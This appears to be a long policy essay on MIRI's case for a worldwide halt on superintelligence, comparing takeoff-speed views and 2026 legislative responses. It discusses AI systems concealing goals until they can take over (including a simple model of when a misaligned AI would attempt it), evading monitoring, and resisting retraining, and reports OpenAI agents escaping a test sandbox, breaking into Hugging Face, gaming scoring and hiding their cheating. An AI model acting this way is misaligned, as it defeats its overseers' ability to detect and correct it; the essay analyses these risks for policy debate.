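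But a lot does change in one night. Galvanic has adopted a powerful new technique, and Sable develops a way of thinking that the company's monitoring tools can't follow. A defender of the book replied that none of this is unprecedented. The book mentions AIs that had thought about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, and the defender compared Sable's technical advances to those between two real generations of OpenAI's models. In the defender's view, Sable is the first system clever enough for its plan to work, and some system has to be the first in any story. The defender expected reality to be a bit smoother than the story.

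Another commenter suggested that the story would work even without a jump in ability, because oversight can fail suddenly while ability rises smoothly. For example, a humourless overseer can keep an earnest AI in line, but may no longer understand what the AI's thoughts mean once it learns sarcasm, even though the AI is hardly any cleverer.

This makes Collier's revised objection less relevant to takeoff speed than it first appears. A company could release one model a year for ten years, each slightly better than the last, and the seventh might be the first that the company's tools fail to control. The takeoff would be gradual even though the failure was sudden. The important question is whether developers can learn enough from the first six models to prevent that failure.

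### The mock dictator

MIRI's *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's supplement, gives the fullest version of the argument that developers can't be sure their methods will work. "Before" is the period when no AI could kill everyone or successfully resist correction, and "After" is the period when one could. Developers need methods that work After, but they have to test them Before.

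Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. To test whether he would abuse his power, you first make him the mock dictator of your town, and he behaves very well. But the townspeople are watching him, and they can still beat him up and refuse him the job. As the real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which he couldn't do in the test. He may have behaved well because he is decent, or only because he knew the townspeople could still stop him.

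An AI that can't yet take over is in the same position as Bob in the town. If it has unwanted goals, behaving well may be the best way to pursue them for now. Developers could try to trick it into thinking it can seize power, but this would only test an AI stupid enough to be fooled. An AI that has built a real weapon or found a real escape route is cleverer and knows its situation in detail. Developers could also examine the AI's internal workings to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. But that prediction would rely on a theory of how minds change as they become more intelligent, which nobody can fully test until the more intelligent AI exists.

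MIRI accepts that evidence from Before is useful, but argues that it can still mislead. Its example is Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have needed remarkable courage to forbid the flight because of Mercury, and MIRI thinks a realistic regulator probably could not even tell that it should be forbidden. MIRI gives this as one reason it has little hope in an international coalition that would build superintelligence carefully, and wants people to leave the problem alone.

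Harms's one-shot claim does not assume that future AI will be very different. If astronomers find an asteroid late, engineers may have time for only one attempt to deflect it, even though their experience with earlier spacecraft is fully relevant. Harms accepts that a long period with weaker AIs would probably improve people's alignment skills, and he compares it to practising on easy opponents in a video game. But he says this only prepares developers for the final attempt and does not give them a second one.

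That answers Collier's claim that continuous progress provides more than one shot, if a shot means an attempt to align an AI that could take over. It doesn't establish how likely the attempt is to fail. Engineers who had deflected a thousand asteroids would also get only one attempt at a slightly larger one, but most people would expect them to succeed.

### Many small steps across the line

The computer scientist Boaz Barak pressed this point in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He expects a long sequence of models, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, with companies trusting each one slightly more than the last. Between being mock dictator of a town and dictator of the world, Bob would work as an intern, then a manager, and perhaps later a real mayor, and his mistakes at each stage would have real consequences. Barak thinks people would notice any tendency to deceive them long before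 Bob could kill them all. He also doubts that AIs could hide their intentions perfectly while they are still imperfect at everything else.

Yudkowsky replied that the gap lies between failures people can learn from and failures that leave nobody alive. "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them," he wrote. He complained that some people always mistake this for a claim about hard takeoffs or a single dominant AI. This is probably his clearest statement that the argument doesn't depend on speed.

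A simple model shows how smooth progress could lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI with unwanted goals values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and continued cooperation at some number c in between. If p is its chance of success, an attempt is worth p on average, so the AI will try only when

p > c.

Even if p rises slowly from one model to the next, whether developers get a warning depends on c. If c is 0.9, every model behaves well as p climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.89, so developers get no warning before a first attempt that has at least a 90 per cent chance of success. If c is 0.1, the first attempt comes when it would still fail almost nine times in ten, so developers will probably get a warning shot.

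The model favours MIRI's argument by assuming that the AI knows its chances of success. Real AIs might overestimate their chances and try too early. AIs with different goals would also have different values of c, so the impatient ones would reveal themselves first. An AI might even gamble on a 10 per cent chance because it expects to be replaced by successors with different goals. These are all reasons to expect warnings, but they don't guarantee them.

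Barak didn't expect a model to keep its goals secret and wait for a later generation to act on them. Another participant in the discussion replied with a hypothetical case in which AIs can reliably conceal their intentions above some level of ability, X, but can't take over until a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch and study only the AIs below X, and their methods would have to keep working up to Y. A slower takeoff would put more years between X and Y, but if the AIs were hiding, those years would produce mostly reassuring evidence. The participant agreed with Barak that researchers would probably get to study scheming AIs in advance, but thought the work could easily go badly, especially if self-improving AI left them very little time.

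Takeoff speed matters because researchers can do more in ten years than in ten weeks. But the extra time only helps if AIs reveal their faults and developers correct the causes rather than the symptoms. Barak admits that people might "explain away" the failures, in which case they would fail despite having had many chances.

Existing methods have a mixed record. The book describes how companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese. Collier replied that many supervision techniques have worked well. One of Barak's critics wanted the models of 2025 to almost never lie or delete a customer's code before companies built stronger ones, because it is hard to trust developers with the difficult problem if they can't fix the easy ones.

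MIRI's argument shows that gradual progress can't remove the final untested step. But a commenter on Barak's post noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tried it there. An untested situation may not differ from the tested ones in a way that matters. To justify being nearly certain of failure, MIRI also has to show that the difference would defeat every method developers might have by then, and the example of Bob can't show that.

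### How sure one has to be to want a halt

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, also criticised the book for relying on discontinuous growth in AI ability. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that MIRI considers present alignment work insufficient rather than irrelevant. In the comments, MacAskill restated his position and asked how anyone could be confident that all such work would be insufficient, even with help from advanced AI and extra time, so that only a worldwide halt would make a difference.

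MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 40 per cent. His best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, it will make three to five years' worth of progress in one year. He put the chance of a much larger jump in progress at 10 to 20 per cent, and said that his more muted forecast might explain much of why he was more optimistic than some of his colleagues. He favoured taking many helpful measures at once, including some to slow the process down, over relying only on a moratorium.

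One reader reversed MacAskill's question, asking how anyone could be so confident that the work would be *sufficient*. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to build superintelligence soon, but less so to MacAskill, who thought the option of slowing down would be extremely valuable. A 20 per cent risk is a strong reason to act, but it does not establish whether a halt of several decades is better than a dozen smaller measures.

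Bensinger acknowledged that he had misjudged MacAskill's position. He also wrote that MIRI cared much more about whether people support monitoring chips and being able to stop than about whether they put the risk at 20 to 50 per cent or much higher. Buck, another participant, pointed out that the book still emphasised the much stronger claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. The weaker claim would be enough to justify an off-switch and, for some people, a halt, and it depends much less on assumptions about takeoff.

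Kraus reaches a similar view in his Lawfare review. He thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds one. He can't see why the authors expect a "clean break" between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are too dangerous, and guesses they have in mind something like the leap from chimpanzees to people. Without such a leap, he thinks, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

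Kraus also finds the world around Sable implausible. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important unsolved problem in mathematics, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing and there are no meaningful regulations. When the plague comes, nobody suspects an AI. Kraus expects job losses, scams and perhaps bioterrorism to alarm the public well before that point. The supplement says that alarm may grow, but that "Humanity isn't great at responding to shocks." Kraus replies that it would take a book to assess that claim. The claim is a strange one for MIRI to make if it turned to governments because a gradual takeoff would give them shocks to learn from.

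### What follows for the takeoff explanation

If Yudkowsky and Harms are right, the argument for a halt holds whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years. In that case, a belief about takeoff speed can't explain why Yudkowsky and Soares asked for a halt.

If Collier is right, the book's argument depends on a sudden change, which gradual progress would make less likely. She concludes that the book's strict limits on chips follow from specific beliefs about how superintelligence will arrive, and that people with different beliefs should want different policies. Someone who came to expect a gradual takeoff would then have less reason to demand a halt beforehand, which is the opposite of what the takeoff explanation requires.

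MIRI's argument probably depends partly on a fast takeoff. The case for treating superintelligence as extremely dangerous still holds if takeoff is gradual, because the last step remains untested. But it becomes much harder to maintain that every attempt will fail or that nothing short of a halt would help. A gradual takeoff doesn't strengthen any version of the argument.

The takeoff explanation could still be right in another form. Yudkowsky and Soares may have wanted a halt for reasons unrelated to speed, but come to think they could get one because AI would frighten governments gradually. The book's argument doesn't rule this out, since the book appeared more than two years after the TIME article and they may have refined their reasons in the meantime. But this version would explain only why they expected governments to listen.

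## People with other takeoff views and what they asked of governments

If MIRI's demand for a halt followed from its view of takeoff, people with other views should have asked governments for something else. Some comparisons nearly isolate the effect of this belief, though people always differ on others too. Christiano argued for years that takeoff would be gradual. Bostrom took a fast takeoff seriously but did not ask for a halt. Others expect gradual change and disagree about whether governments should restrict AI at all.

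MIRI's position is at one extreme. Soares told the magazine Persuasion, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that the most likely result of building superintelligence is "literally everybody on the planet dying".

### Christiano as a gradualist

In 2018 Christiano explained to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast, why he expected AI to transform the world gradually. He also published an essay that year measuring takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. A participant in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online discussion with Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought the essay had been "pretty influential in shifting views" among effective altruists. This is good evidence for one part of the takeoff explanation, that belief in a gradual takeoff spread before the governance turn. But the participant described the change as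 growing scepticism about the classic arguments for worrying about AI, and people who become less worried have less reason to demand anything of governments.

Christiano was fairly optimistic. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk at 10 per cent, counting only alignment failures in a narrow sense. He guessed that excellent work might reduce this to 5 per cent, and that one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of the reduction. That person would have a one in 20,000 chance of preventing such a failure, which he considered worthwhile. This argument for joining a small field does not depend on governments taking an interest.

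By October 2023 Christiano was asking for more, and was leading a push for "responsible scaling policies", in which a company commits itself to stronger safeguards as its AI's abilities become more dangerous. We would expect a gradualist to favour this kind of rule, since it assumes that somebody can measure the danger as it grows. *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from that month, gives his probability of extremely powerful AI as 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. From 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the American government's main AI agency.

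Christiano's move into government fits the takeoff explanation better than anything in Yudkowsky's career does. Christiano had long expected a gradual takeoff and had proposed measures suited to one before he went to work for the government. His statements since then fit the explanation much less well.

### An intelligence explosion within six months

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (9 September 2026), Christiano explained why he had joined the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. He thought companies might fully automate AI research within anywhere from several months to several years. Better training methods would then directly produce more and better automated researchers, which would improve the methods again. He called the evidence very uncertain, but thought this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

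If so, he wrote, AI could make more algorithmic progress within six months of full automation than it had since the invention of the transformer nearly a decade earlier. That would be about eighteen times the average pace of those years, and he believed it would produce superintelligence. A takeoff this short is fast in the sense used here. The feedback that Yudkowsky described to Hanson in 2008 also drives it, although Christiano expects it to happen in large, well-known companies after years of public progress.

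Two months later, in November, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto named after Geoffrey Hinton. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two thirds, based on low-confidence data. In early 2022 he had put the probability of a fast takeoff at 30 per cent. The 2022 figure is for takeoff as a whole and the newer ones are for the pace of AI research, so they aren't directly comparable, but he has clearly moved towards expecting a faster takeoff.

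One reason for his latest increase was a Center for AI Safety test made up of jobs that take a freelancer about ten hours. AI systems had gone from completing under 2 per cent of them acceptably to around 40 per cent in a year. He also thought that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as asking what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, because researchers have to run experiments, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

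The most direct evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Christiano said they had reached a conclusion similar to his but could not publish the results. In an interview with Patel that month, he said the data were consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled in pace over six to twelve months. That is far less than an eighteenfold increase. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought METR's finding was what everyone would have expected from the public trends and the remarks of company staff.

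Christiano has moved toward Yudkowsky's view without fully adopting it. He told Patel that his most obvious mistake had been to expect slower progress, a mistake about dates as much as about takeoff. Mowshowitz thought that, apart from the timing, Christiano's account was remarkably close to what he might have said in 2016. Christiano has always expected powerful AI to change the world very quickly by historical standards. But he now thinks the decisive stage may well take months, and that existing methods of assessing risk would probably not detect in time that it was going wrong.

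### Slowing down before a shutdown becomes necessary

Christiano opened the first lecture by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the American military. In the transcript published by Christiano and Wiblin, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expected the real chance to be much lower but still exceptionally high, because people would take more care.

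In September he had put the overall risk at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1, and significantly above 10 if companies went at full speed. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless they slowed down. He presents all these figures as subjective judgements, so the change from 4 to around 10 per cent is less informative than the change in what he thinks people should do.

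Christiano wants AI development to slow down now. According to his host Rob Wiblin's summary of the third lecture, he called for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and thought the time gained should go into the security and governance needed "to hit the brakes later when it counts". He had also written in his September statement that companies could do a lot on their own, including slowing down, but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries.

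In his second lecture, he explained why AI that had already become dangerous would be hard to shut down. Anyone who stopped using it would lose out to companies and countries that kept using it. Enough people would have to agree to turn it off, and the AI might interfere with their attempts to agree. He added in the Patel interview that if a company develops a dangerous model and holds it back, a rival state may steal it, which would put the company in a close race with somebody even less careful.

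These difficulties are mostly arguments against waiting. As AI improves, people depend on it more, it gets better at manipulating them, and it becomes more valuable to steal, so a shutdown is easiest before anyone urgently needs one. Scher and colleagues gave a similar reason for stopping early. But the danger of theft is an argument against pausing unprepared, which is why Christiano emphasizes security more than announcing a halt. He also seems to want a shorter delay than MIRI, which expects to wait, perhaps for decades, for smarter people to solve alignment.

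Christiano's requests became more drastic as the takeoff he expected became shorter, which is the opposite of what the takeoff explanation predicts. His timelines also shortened, so the shorter takeoff may not have been the cause. He had also seen AI systems cheat and attack other companies' computers, which made him take misalignment more seriously. He was not relying on his own research to solve the problem, and in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he puts the chance that his Alignment Research Center will succeed at closer to 10 per cent than 50.

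### Bostrom and the cost of waiting

Bostrom's example suggests that interest in governance doesn't require belief in a gradual takeoff. He wrote the first version of a paper on government policy for superintelligence with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn in 2016, seven years before MIRI's turn, when few politicians were interested. In the published version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume that superintelligence will arrive this century. They think that early versions might quickly build better ones, "plausibly leading to an 'intelligence explosion'", and that economic growth might increase by several orders of magnitude.

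Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's existing priorities, whatever they are, rather than choosing one set of values and working out the best policy. For example, a person who already cares about international cooperation should care about it more, because competing developers may neglect safety in order to finish first, and because superintelligence might discover cheap weapons that could destroy humanity. They recommend more safety research and stronger global institutions. They also suggest that a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage might be better, since that actor could use the advantage to stabilise the world in an emergency. MIRI's technical team later rated a national project of this kind as highly dangerous.

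Bostrom and colleagues differ from MIRI most clearly on how much harm waiting would do. They want superintelligence to arrive soon enough to benefit people alive today, since it might cure ageing. Someone who cares a great deal about the survival of existing people may therefore want it fairly quickly, despite the danger.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so if that rate stayed constant, about 20 per cent of the people alive today would die during a 30-year halt. Suppose that superintelligence would save everyone still living if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly, and that the halt would remove the danger completely. For the people alive today, the halt is then worth having only if the risk without it is above 20 per cent. If the halt only halved the risk, p, it would be worth having when

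0.8 × (1 − p/2) > 1 − p,

which means that p must be above one third. Soares's estimate passes either test easily, and a coin flip passes too. MacAskill's range of 1 to 40 per cent falls on both sides. Anyone who gives weight to future generations should accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, so two people can agree about both takeoff and danger and still disagree about a halt.

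The paper is weaker evidence about political action than about belief. Academics whose job was to study governance wrote it as a chapter for an Oxford University Press book, which is very different from asking a senator for a law. But it does show that, years before ChatGPT, some people who took a fast takeoff seriously thought government policy was worth working on.

### Byrnes and a takeoff that needs few chips

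Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a faster takeoff than Christiano does. In his 2025 essays *Foom & Doom*, he argued that superintelligence will probably come from a new kind of AI that learns more as a brain does, and that it will take very little further research to get from a version that seems unimportant to an overwhelming one. He also thinks it will need little hardware. He is pessimistic about the result. Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, recalled in the episode *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"* that he and Byrnes had agreed their previous conversation was "not really a doom debate, it's just doom".

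Byrnes therefore shares MIRI's two main reasons for wanting governments to act in advance, but if he is right about the hardware, the chip limits in MIRI's draft treaty would probably miss the AI he fears. A halt on language models might even encourage talented researchers to look for alternatives. Someone with his views could reasonably support a pause to gain time, or decide that technical work was a better use of their own, because a high risk and a fast takeoff don't determine whether a halt can be enforced.

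### Gradualists for and against restrictions

Hanson had argued against a sudden local takeoff in 2008 and remained sceptical. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he estimated that AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level at the rate of progress that researchers in various subfields had reported to him. The systems of 2026 have made that estimate look far too long. His February 2023 blog post *Foom Liability* proposed that AI makers pay extra damages when their systems cause harm in ways that resemble Yudkowsky's scenario, for example by improving themselves or deceiving their owners. Insurers would then have a reason to demand precautions. The proposal works only if small disasters come before large ones, because nobody could sue after human extinction.

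Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case against drastic restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to develop and test uses for it and change how people work. They consider estimates of the probability of extinction too poorly founded to guide policy. They also oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because they think this would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by improving cyber defences, reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers.

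Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Christiano mostly about where the important change will happen. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new AI system, but an AI company can use one for its own research the day training finishes. If automated research can produce superintelligence inside a few companies, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ability alone gives an AI that much power over the world, and think people can keep control through ordinary safeguards. Evidence that hospitals are slow to buy software doesn't settle whether they are right about this.

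A gradualist can also support a halt. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence killing everyone. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Casper expects people to lose their abilities and influence gradually while a handful of companies acquire enormous power. He supports a pause, taxes on AI companies and strict regulation. He also opposes research on aligning superintelligence with its makers' goals, because it would make those companies even more powerful.

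### Comparing the cases

The table gives each person's position at the date shown.

| Who and when | Takeoff | Risk | Timeline | What governments or companies should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Probably fast | Extinction is the most likely outcome of superintelligence | Median of 9 years to AGI among its researchers | Halt worldwide in advance |
| Christiano, 2018–2023 | Gradual | About 10%, for alignment failures only | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | Tighten company safeguards as AI improves |
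| Christiano, 2026 | Possibly months after full automation of AI research | Coin flip if built as fast as possible; 15% over three years, all things considered | One in three chance of superintelligence within a year without slowing | Slow down now and prepare to stop |
| Bostrom and colleagues, 2016–2020 | Plausibly an intelligence explosion | Not very small | This century, by assumption | Coordinate internationally and fund safety work |
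| Byrnes, 2025 | Very fast, on little hardware | High | No date | Limits on chips would probably miss the danger |
| Hanson, 2016–2023 | Gradual | Low | Centuries at past rates | Make AI companies liable and insured |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Gradual | They reject such estimates | Decades for broad effects | Build resilience; avoid drastic restrictions |
| Casper | Gradual loss of human influence | Low for extinction | No date | Pause, tax and regulate |

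The table has only eight rows, two of them about the same man. That is far too few for statistics, and a different selection could easily give a different pattern. The people also influenced one another. Christiano and Yudkowsky had debated takeoff directly, and Bostrom thanked Christiano, Hanson, Grace, Muehlhauser, Soares and Tallinn in his paper's acknowledgements. The table is more useful for refuting the claim that one belief always leads to one request than for showing how often it does.

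### Pessimism and the demand for a halt

Pessimism predicts fairly well who wants a halt. MIRI is the most pessimistic and asks for the most. Christiano asked for conditional safeguards when he put the risk around 10 per cent, and for an immediate slowdown when he thought a reckless project would be as likely as not to end in a takeover. Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor are much less worried and oppose any such measures. Comparing Christiano with his earlier self is the most useful, because it holds his temperament and general outlook roughly constant.

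Casper doesn't fit the hypothesis if pessimism means expecting extinction. He fits better if pessimism includes other bad outcomes, but then the hypothesis becomes hard to refute, since almost everybody who wants to stop something expects it to turn out badly. Fear can also lead to a milder request than a halt. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes a warning from Amodei, who asked for a voluntary slowdown, at least among American laboratories.

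### Takeoff speed and the form of the request

Views on takeoff speed predict the form of a request less well. MIRI expects a fast takeoff and wants a ban in advance, while Hanson's liability rule and Christiano's earlier policies depend on evidence that would accumulate during a gradual takeoff. But Bostrom and colleagues took an intelligence explosion seriously without proposing a ban, and Casper wants a pause although he expects a slow decline.

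Trust in whoever would control AI may explain some of these exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would concentrate power, so they want AI to spread. Casper also fears concentrated power, but thinks companies will cause it if governments leave them alone. He can therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that change will be gradual and still give governments the opposite advice.

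Christiano's 2026 proposal combines the two forms. He wants a slowdown before anyone has seen an intelligence explosion, which fits his view that one could take only six months. He also wants better measurements, so that governments and companies can decide when to slow further or stop. His plan depends on them noticing the danger and being able to act within those months, which MIRI's plan is designed to make unnecessary.

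## How governments and the public responded

MIRI's new strategy depended on persuading officials and voters. By December 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States had proposed laws to ban superintelligence and to seek a worldwide ban. Neither country's government supported these proposals, and the companies building the most advanced AI had begun to ask for milder measures.

### From a warning to a demand for prohibition

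In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the extinction-risk statement that encouraged Bourgon. The statement contained no proposals for addressing the danger, so the heads of the leading AI companies could sign it and continue building AI. It made concern about the danger more respectable, but a senator could agree with it and still vote against a halt.

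That December, Bourgon took part in a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios", one of a series on AI that Senate leaders had organised. The invitation is better evidence of official interest than the question that drew laughter at a White House briefing, but it gave MIRI only a chance to be heard. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to evaluate advanced AI, including systems that match or exceed human thinking in most fields and might change themselves to escape control. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill went to the Commerce Committee and the full Senate has not debated it.

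In October 2025, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Like MIRI's proposal, the letter's would stop development by default. But it includes no limit on training and no plan for dealing with a country that refuses, and people as far apart politically as Bannon and Rice might not have agreed on those points.

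### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

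The agents did not hurt anybody, as far as is known, but the incident is closer than Covid to what people worried about AI had been predicting, because many copies of an AI worked together against their makers' instructions and the makers didn't notice. Sobel, a British Labour MP, called it "an early warning shot" in an article for the website PoliticsHome.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 153 million views within 36 hours, according to an opinion article on the progressive website Common Dreams. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. Politicians who spoke up that month may have been responding to Coxon as much as to the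 agents, which makes the political effect of the break-in harder to measure.

### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons as a Ten Minute Rule motion (UK Parliament, 2026). This procedure lets a member without a government post argue briefly for a new law.

The bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. It also provides for monitoring and restricting systems that might lead to superintelligence. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the ban would apply to a system that can seriously damage national security because it can bypass, replace or disable the human authorities responsible. The bill therefore defines superintelligence by its power over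 a state, while MIRI's draft treaty uses the amount of computation used in training, which inspectors can check before anyone knows what the system can do.

Very few bills of this kind become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. On the day Sobel presented his bill, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The government does accept that the danger might be real. In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But when the Lords asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the government pointed to a bill to encourage growth and to its AI Security Institute's research.

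Sobel has also proposed a "kill switch" amendment to a cyber security bill, with support from more than ten members of different parties. It would let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down during an AI emergency. It looks more like MIRI's off-switch than any other proposal before a legislature, but it would apply only in Britain, and a minister would have to recognise the emergency in time to use it. MIRI wanted governments to be able to stop development before an emergency began.

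### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and presented the text on 23 September. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders's office gave the July break-in as one of the main reasons for the bill in its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

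The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence and use tools such as export controls to prevent its development elsewhere.

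What the permanent ban would cover depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president said it might count as artificial general intelligence. A court could plausibly decide that such a model was already illegal under the bill. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, but companies would have good reason to fight over this wording.

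The pause would be shorter than MIRI's halt because it would end when officials had finished their rules, whether or not anybody had solved alignment. America would stop before it had an agreement with China, and Casar acknowledged that people inside and outside the industry had objected to this. Under MIRI's draft, both countries would stop together, which avoids the problem, but the halt could not begin without a treaty.

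Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who also favored stricter rules, praised Sanders and Casar but wanted "a more measured approach" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and lower costs for families.

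*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, as of 2 December, the bill had not moved since reaching the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November, so they would control which bills got a vote when Sanders reintroduced it, as he planned to do in January 2027. But many Democrats had not said they wanted a ban, and Trump could veto one.

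### Trump and the voluntary accord

Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the United Nations later that month, he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". MIRI argues the opposite, that nobody wins because whoever builds superintelligence can't control it. Yudkowsky had feared in 2021 that officials who took AI seriously would try to build it first, and Trump's speech fits that fear. Opinion within the administration may not be uniform, since Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

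On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to "self-police". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. The accord has no legal penalty for companies that break it and doesn't restrict how capable AI may become.

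### Pacing and halting

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay earlier that month called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He thought a more capable swarm like July's might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him.

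At the end of November Amodei went further. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic would delay the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on that model's successors. Amodei also asked for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, which others in the industry attacked at once. On the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards at each new level of ability.

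People easily mistake these plans for a halt. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described Amodei as "halting development" of Anthropic's most advanced models. A halt stops development until some condition is met, while pacing lets companies continue more slowly. If superintelligence is two years away at full speed, working at half speed gives researchers two more years. To give them the thirty years that Yudkowsky guessed they might need, companies would have to work at one fifteenth of full speed, which is hardly different from stopping. People's views of pacing therefore depend mostly on how hard they think alignment is.

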